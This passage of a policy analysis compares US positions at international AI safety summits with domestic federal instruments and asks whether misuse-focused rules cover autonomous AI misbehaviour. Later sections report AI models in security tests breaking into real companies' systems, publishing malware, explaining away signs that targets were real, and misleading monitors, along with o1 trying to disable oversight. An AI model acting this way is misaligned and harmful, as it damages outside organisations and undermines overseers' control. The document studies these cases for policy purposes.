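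The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe without adequate safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government, a host of the Seoul summit, said in its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds. The only examples in the release's opening summary are biological and chemical weapons, while the evasion of oversight appears further down.

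A threshold for propensity would have been particularly hard to set. Testers can assess how much a model helps a non-expert develop weapons, but for evasion they would have to decide how often a model may deceive its overseers in a test, and whether a rate of 1% in an artificial situation indicates anything about its behaviour in ordinary use.

### The companies' commitments

In Seoul, sixteen companies promised more than the White House had obtained from companies in July 2023, in commitments that set no consequence for a bad test result. Companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to share how they assess risks and which ones they would consider "intolerable", according to Channels Television, a Nigerian broadcaster. They also agreed not to deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below their limits.

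The Seoul promise lets each company set its own limits, so it did not require any of them to treat replication as intolerable. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both downgraded replication in their safety frameworks within a year of the summit, and neither change obviously broke the promise.

### What the United States contributed in Seoul

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategic vision for AISI as the summit opened. Her department's announcement, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, lists three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice, and supporting institutions and coordination. It says AISI would test advanced models for "potential and emerging risks", but does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or any other specific risk.

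Raimondo spoke of "very real dangers" if AI "is not developed and deployed responsibly". Her wording places responsibility on people, but it could include a developer who carelessly releases a misaligned model. She also wanted "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI. China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, took part in the discussions in Seoul but is not among the countries listed in the ministerial statement.

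The main American contribution was organisational. Raimondo announced that the United States would help launch a network of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies, building on AISI's existing work with Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European AI Office. The network could study deceptive models as easily as weapons, but its creation does not show that the United States wanted it to study deception.

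### The San Francisco meeting, November 2024

The Commerce and State Departments arranged the network's first meeting for 20 and 21 November 2024. The official invitation, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024), describes the purpose as cooperation on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy development" of AI.

AISI set up TRAINS, its task force on national security testing, on the day the meeting was due to open. Its announcement of this domestic programme did not mention evasion of oversight, which the governments of the partners it was hosting had recognised as a possible severe risk.

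Working with Britain brought AISI closer to the subject of loss of control. In the two institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1, published the following month, the British institute ran the "Avoid Shutdown" task, which was more relevant to loss of control than anything in AISI's published part.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

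According to Reuters, the Paris summit statement's priorities include making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and sustainable for people and the planet. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada also refers to human rights, narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Safety is one of many desirable qualities in the text. The statement does not appear to mention loss of control or misalignment, or to contain the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by the time of the summit.

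The United States did not reject a warning about loss of control when it refused to sign the Paris statement. Signatories including France had accepted much stronger wording on loss of control in Seoul nine months earlier.

### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at the Paris summit by saying he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He made four main points in *Remarks* (Vance, 2025): American AI should remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free from ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers. He added that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

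The dangers Vance described were all harms that people cause deliberately. He said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the administration would protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse". He also said that large companies might use AI to censor people or control their thoughts.

Vance stated this view most clearly near the end of the speech, when he compared AI with a sword he had held that once belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He described such weapons as "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty and prosperity in the right ones. The comparison works for misuse, since a model that can write attack software is more dangerous in the hands of a ransomware gang than in those of a company testing its own network. It works less well for autonomous misbehaviour, because a sword does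 nothing unless somebody picks it up, whereas the engineers in the coding agent example lost control of the agent even though they were the right people to use it.

Vance's main argument against safety rules was that established companies often ask for them, so governments should consider whether a rule would help the public or protect those companies from competition. This is a reasonable test for any regulation, but it does not show whether the danger is real. The argument is also weaker against the reporting duty that Trump had just revoked, because the Bureau of Industry and Security expected that duty to affect at most 15 well-resourced companies.

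Vance acknowledged that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but said that "focus matters". He did not specify in the speech which concerns should remain.

Harris and Vance disagreed about regulation and about how much attention safety deserved, but neither described a system that acts against its operators' intentions in their main speech on AI abroad. The change of administration altered the American position on what governments should do about AI much more than the American description of the danger.

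### Why the United States did not sign

Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its decision. Several explanations appeared in the following days, with different kinds of evidence behind them:

| Explanation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Too much emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and diversity | Reported American objections, according to CSIS |
| Opposition to strict regulation | A source close to the organisers, quoted by PYMNTS, a business news site |
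| Fear that "excessive regulation" would stifle the industry | Vance's speech, as used by Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* |
| A clash between inclusive AI and the administration's opposition to "ideological bias" | A scholar's interpretation in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* |

The first and last explanations fit the administration's other statements best. Trump had objected to ideological bias less than three weeks before the summit, in Executive Order 14179, and Vance used very similar language in Paris. Opposition to regulation explains the speech well, but it explains less well why the US refused to sign a text that imposed no rules.

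None of these explanations mentions loss of control. There is no sign that American officials objected to the Paris statement because it contained too much or too little about that danger.

Britain's objection was closer to the second. A spokesperson quoted by CSIS complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". PYMNTS also quoted a British government source who noted that the approach in Paris differed from that of the 2023 summit. The two governments refused to sign for different reasons, so whether a government signed is not enough to infer its views.

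The statement was probably close to final before Vance spoke. On 7 February the Council of the European Union sent its members' delegations a version "to be adopted" at the summit, published with only a small change to the title as the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). This does not show when the United States decided not to sign or what changes its negotiators had asked for.

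### Wording abroad and work at home

Setting the summit texts beside domestic policy shows how far the US government acted on the wording it had accepted:

| Period | Text the US joined abroad | Domestic policy | Federal work on AI that evades control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Bletchley: "unintended issues of control" | Executive Order 14110: evasion of control as one of three examples | None assigned |
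| Summer 2024 | Seoul: capability or propensity to evade oversight | First draft of NIST AI 800-1: deliberate misuse only | None assigned |
| Autumn 2024 | None new on risks | NSM-25: tests of "system autonomy" | AISI to test new models |
| February 2025 | None | NSM-25 still in force, Executive Order 14110 revoked | AISI's testing duty unchanged |

For most of the period from Bletchley to October 2024, the United States accepted language on loss of control at international summits but did not act on it domestically. The gap was widest in July 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute published guidance that left out misalignment, two months after the United States had recognised at the Seoul summit that misalignment needed preventing.

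Five months after the Seoul summit, NSM-25 brought US policy partly into line with the summit's wording by directing AISI to test for autonomy. Biden issued the memorandum to carry out an instruction in Executive Order 14110, so it may have had nothing to do with the summit. The memorandum also fell short of the Seoul wording, because the specific tests it required all measured capabilities.

One reason for the gap is that joining a statement is much easier than creating a programme. Ministers in Seoul only had to recognise that a risk "could be posed". To act on it at home, the administration needed an agency with the right expertise, a way to measure the problem, and a legal basis for any duty on companies. The Defense Production Act suited questions about weapons and industrial capacity better than questions about a model's tendencies.

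Another possible explanation is that American officials cared less about loss of control than their British hosts did. Harris's and Raimondo's statements are consistent with this, but also with officials taking the danger seriously and choosing to talk about harms the public would recognise. It is not possible to tell which is true without the negotiating records.

By the Paris summit, the relationship between US statements abroad and policy at home had reversed. Vance dismissed safety concerns in front of other governments while a US testing institute was still under presidential instructions to check new models for autonomy. Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick left autonomy off the renamed institute's list of subjects.

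### The position in late 2026

The summits continued in New Delhi in February 2026, but the most recent evidence of the American position is from that November. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States did not sign, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did.

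Ten days later, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His opposition to regulation is close to what Vance said in Paris. His remark about "bad elements" is a little more cautious in tone, though it leaves unclear whether he meant people or AI systems.

The administration refused to join the Paris Call, but it has taken some steps to address loss of control. In September 2026 it had obtained promises from leading companies to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, and in October NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on agents that take "uninstructed" actions. Their definition is more precise than anything in the Bletchley or Seoul texts. The administration has been more willing to deal with the problem through American companies and agencies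 than through agreements with other governments.

The Bletchley declaration describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The description issued under Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models uses the same words but omits the declaration's warning about issues of control.

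## Whether the misuse definitions cover an AI that acts on its own

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. No attacker was using the models, and nobody had asked them to enter those systems, so the cases can be used to test how far these policies cover an AI system that acts on its own.

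### Four break-ins during security tests

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a made-up target and find hidden information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them with internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had noticed. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to released versions, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

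- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
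- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after trying and failing to abort its task.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly believed that everything they reached was simulated. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. After a longer investigation, it identified two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that a system was real, and recklessness, in which a model kept pursuing its task even when this could do harm.

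The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Investigators changed the evidence the model saw and restarted it from points in the record. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 behaved more as if it had misunderstood the assignment, because it attacked much less often once investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

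The open internet connection was therefore an accident, but the models' use of it ranged from a mistake to autonomous misbehaviour. The misbehaviour was limited, in that Anthropic found no model that pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, hid its actions or worked with other agents. Anthropic also considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

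The problem can also arise without a mistaken connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Most of what is known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic itself, which has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

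### The incidents under six federal instruments

Executive Order 14110 was revoked a year before the earliest incident, so the table treats every instrument as if it had been in force throughout. NSM-25 was actually in force during the January and April 2026 incidents, because Trump did not replace it until June.

| Instrument | Models in scope? | Conduct reportable or tested for? | Who had to act? |
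|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, definition | Almost certainly, because of their cyber abilities | No; the definition concerns abilities | Nobody, under the definition alone |
| Order 14110, interim test list | Very likely | Test results reportable; break-ins arguably included | Anthropic, by reporting to Commerce |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Yes | No; its incident reports cover misuse | Nobody; the advice was voluntary |
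| NSM-25 | Yes, if Anthropic cooperated | Tests for autonomy, as a capability | AISI, later CAISI |
| Action Plan | Yes, for cyber risks | Not specifically, in American models | CAISI and NIST, with no deadline |
| Order 14409 | Depends on a classified threshold | No | NSA director, by deciding whether a model qualifies |

Order 14110 would have covered these models mainly because of what an attacker could do with them, since they fit its definition of a dual-use foundation model through the example about cyberattacks. The example about evading human control fits less well, because it requires deception or obfuscation and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Mythos 5 showed two weak signs of deception, though neither shows that the model meant to mislead anyone. It was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and its written reasoning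 later led an automated monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated.

The reporting duty also depended on how much computing power went into training. In CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), Paul Scharre cited leaked information that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and said that training compute for large models doubled roughly every ten months. At that rate, the largest training runs would reach the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 months. Anthropic's leading models of 2026 would very likely have exceeded that threshold.

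Anthropic would then have had to report the results of these tests, since the interim test list included finding and exploiting software flaws. It is less clear whether a "result" includes an attack on the wrong target, though the order's broad definition of red-teaming, which mentions undesirable system behaviours, suggests that it does. The list's item on self-replication would not have applied, because the models did not copy themselves out of the test environment in the three cases Anthropic first disclosed.

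However, a company can report only what it knows. Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic found the January incident only in August. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them. A quarterly report filed in April could have listed the January test without mentioning that the model had attacked anyone.

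NIST's draft guidance on misuse recommends the kind of test in which these incidents happened, where testers try to get a model's best performance to find out what an attacker could do with it. The draft tells developers to avoid "harm from measuring dangerous activities", which is a good reason to seal off the test environment. But its threat profiles require a malicious actor, and the only people involved in these incidents were testers. Its advice on sharing reports covers only incidents of misuse. In March 2025 the Center for AI Policy asked NIST to include security incidents too, a small change that would probably have covered all four break-ins.

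One sentence in NSM-25, reproduced by AGORA, describes this case well. It states that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems and processes were not protected well enough. The memorandum also directed AISI to test new models for autonomy. A long attack exercise without human help would have been a natural test, but it would have measured only whether a model could complete an attack. To learn whether the model would attack the wrong target, testers would have needed to put such a target within its reach.

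Under the Action Plan, CAISI would test the same models for cyber risks but would look for malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems. The plan's passage on incident response applies when AI systems "fail". Although a model that breaks into its target has, in a narrow sense, succeeded, the passage would cover damage to an outside company's services.

Executive Order 14409 applies to models with "advanced cyber capabilities", but the three break-ins that Anthropic first disclosed needed only basic techniques. A model too weak to qualify might have done the same damage. Officials finalised the order's voluntary testing framework in early August, weeks after the first disclosures. The framework tests how well models can hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News,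 2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the framework, so outsiders could not check whether it also covers attacks that nobody requested.

The federal text that best fits the case, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), came afterwards. It defines a control incident to include uninstructed actions that break "explicit or implicit" limits on a task. The word "implicit" matters because none of Anthropic's prompts had told the models which systems were off limits. One of the ten practices is to notify the government, though this is voluntary. In its July account, Anthropic said it had informed Irregular, the public repository and the affected organisations it could reach. It did not mention telling a federal agency, and none of the six instruments in the table required it to do so by then.

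### Naming the danger

Federal policy can be read as having covered autonomous misbehaviour from the start. Order 14110's definition includes evasion of human control, its interim test list includes self-replication, and NSM-25 includes system autonomy. The Congressional Research Service lends this reading some support by associating the order with a focus on AI safety.

The 2026 incidents weaken it because the order's drafters named deception and self-replication, and the models in these cases apparently did neither. They kept working on an assigned task and disregarded signs that they were harming outsiders. A tester who looked only for the behaviours named in 2023 could have cleared Mythos 5.

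General wording such as "system autonomy" or "undesirable system behaviors" would have worked better, because it covers a reckless model as well as forms of misbehaviour that nobody has yet seen. But such wording does not specify what testers should measure. AISI's two published pre-release tests, for example, measured only what models could do when asked.

### From autonomy tests to security tests

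Another interpretation is that officials named the danger but then gave it too little attention. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS made a version of this argument in July 2025, writing that the Action Plan's emphasis on competition with China "downplays" the threat from powerful AI systems outside any human's control, which they called a possible "shared competitor" for both countries. They suggested that the United States and China might agree to preserve features that make current AI systems easier to control, such as reasoning written in human language.

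The incidents show that the suggestion is useful but has limits. Anthropic's investigators relied mainly on the models' written reasoning to work out what had happened. But the same reasoning had misled the company in July, and it misled one of the monitors that Anthropic later tested on the Mythos 5 record.

The government's testing instructions fit this interpretation fairly well, because autonomy disappeared from them in two steps, in June 2025 and June 2026.

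The rest of the record fits less well. Biden's order gave evading human control as an example, but he never assigned federal work on it, so Trump had no such programme to end. DARPA's research under the Action Plan also moved in the opposite direction.

Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that some members of Congress were criticising the administration's overall AI strategy as "ad-hoc" after the incidents. The criticism fits the timing of the government's work, since officials finalised a test of hacking ability in August and published guidance on uninstructed actions only in October.

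### Whether one test can serve both purposes

The focus on misuse may matter less than its critics think. An AI system needs much the same skill to break into a server whether a criminal directs it or it acts alone, so a government that measures this skill learns something about the danger of misuse and the danger of an AI acting on its own.

Supporters of the Action Plan's evaluations have made related arguments. Caleb Withers wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that testing frontier models reveals more than the models' own direct risks, because it previews the wider security landscape. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed the evaluations and the research on interpretability and control as separate items, so its approval does not depend on the evaluations also serving the purposes of that research.

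Anthropic's results show that a capability test would miss differences in how models behave. The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, but it stopped once it identified its target as real. The comparison is not conclusive, because the internal model kept attacking in most runs when investigators restarted it from earlier points.

A later experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic ran several models through a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If the newer models are at least as good at hacking, a benchmark of hacking skill would rank them as at least as dangerous, although they misbehaved much less often.

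Defenders of capability testing argue, with good reason, that tests of propensity are too unreliable to depend on. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Even its new experiment may not predict real behaviour, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

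A capability test requires less of the tester, because a developer can isolate a model that can break into servers whatever its tendencies are. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Measures against misuse would have helped as well. Anthropic found that the automated cyberattack filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

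This reply is convincing as an argument for containment, because a developer should not wait for proof of bad tendencies before sealing off a model that can attack real systems. But the filters were switched off in these tests because they would have hidden what the models could do, so measuring the danger also meant removing a protection against it.

Containment can also fail, and the outcome then depends on how the model behaves, which is why the difference between 80% and 30% matters. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, so a model's tendencies can change between versions while its hacking score stays the same. A tester who measured only the score would miss improvements and setbacks in those tendencies.

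Capability tests are therefore good for deciding which models need strict containment, but a poor guide to which of those models will misbehave if containment fails. Anthropic has added tests meant to predict such misbehaviour to its pre-release checks, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Government testers could do something similar, although it would be just as uncertain whether their results carry over to the real world.

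### Why officials concentrated on misuse

None of the six instruments gives a reason for putting misuse ahead of autonomous misbehaviour. The wider record suggests three explanations. It documents some of the facts for each, but not the officials' motives.

The Defense Production Act is one possible explanation for the focus on misuse. The reporting duty rested on the act, and the Bureau of Industry and Security tied its questions to national defence. Those links are documented, but it is conjecture that the act steered officials towards hostile people and away from misbehaving models. The part of the order that invokes the act, as published in the Federal Register (2023), also lists self-replication and refers to "safe, reliable, and effective AI", a phrase that covers the risk of a model attacking the wrong target at least as well as the risk of one helping a terrorist. The act cannot explain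 NIST's guidance or the Action Plan, since neither relied on it.

A second explanation is that officials had better evidence of misuse than of autonomous misbehaviour in 2023. They heard warnings about AI-assisted bioweapons that year, but those warnings do not show that officials compared the evidence for the two risks and found misuse better supported. Scharre considered all three dangers in the order's definition speculative. If he was right, the evidence for misuse was at most slightly stronger.

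The explanation is also less convincing for later policies. When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Apollo Research had already reported that OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to disable what it took to be its oversight. Federal guidance on uninstructed actions appeared within three months of the first disclosures in July 2026. This timing suggests officials responded more readily to harm outside the laboratory than to laboratory results.

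The best-documented explanation is that agencies already had the expertise. Under the Action Plan, CAISI is to work with agencies that have "relevant expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks". NSM-25 assigned classified tests according to agencies' areas of expertise, and Biden's order directed the Energy Department to use existing solutions where it could.

These texts show that expertise influenced who did the work. It is a reasonable guess that expertise also determined which dangers received attention, though the texts do not show this. But a government can build expertise it lacks. AISI, for example, did not exist when Biden signed the order in October 2023, and a year later he gave it the job of testing for autonomy.

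The stated policy of Executive Order 14409 includes hardening government and private computer systems "against external threats". A model that breaks out of its developer's test and attacks other companies is a threat to those companies, but the order's category of covered models and its instructions to prosecutors are both written for cases where a person uses AI to attack someone else.
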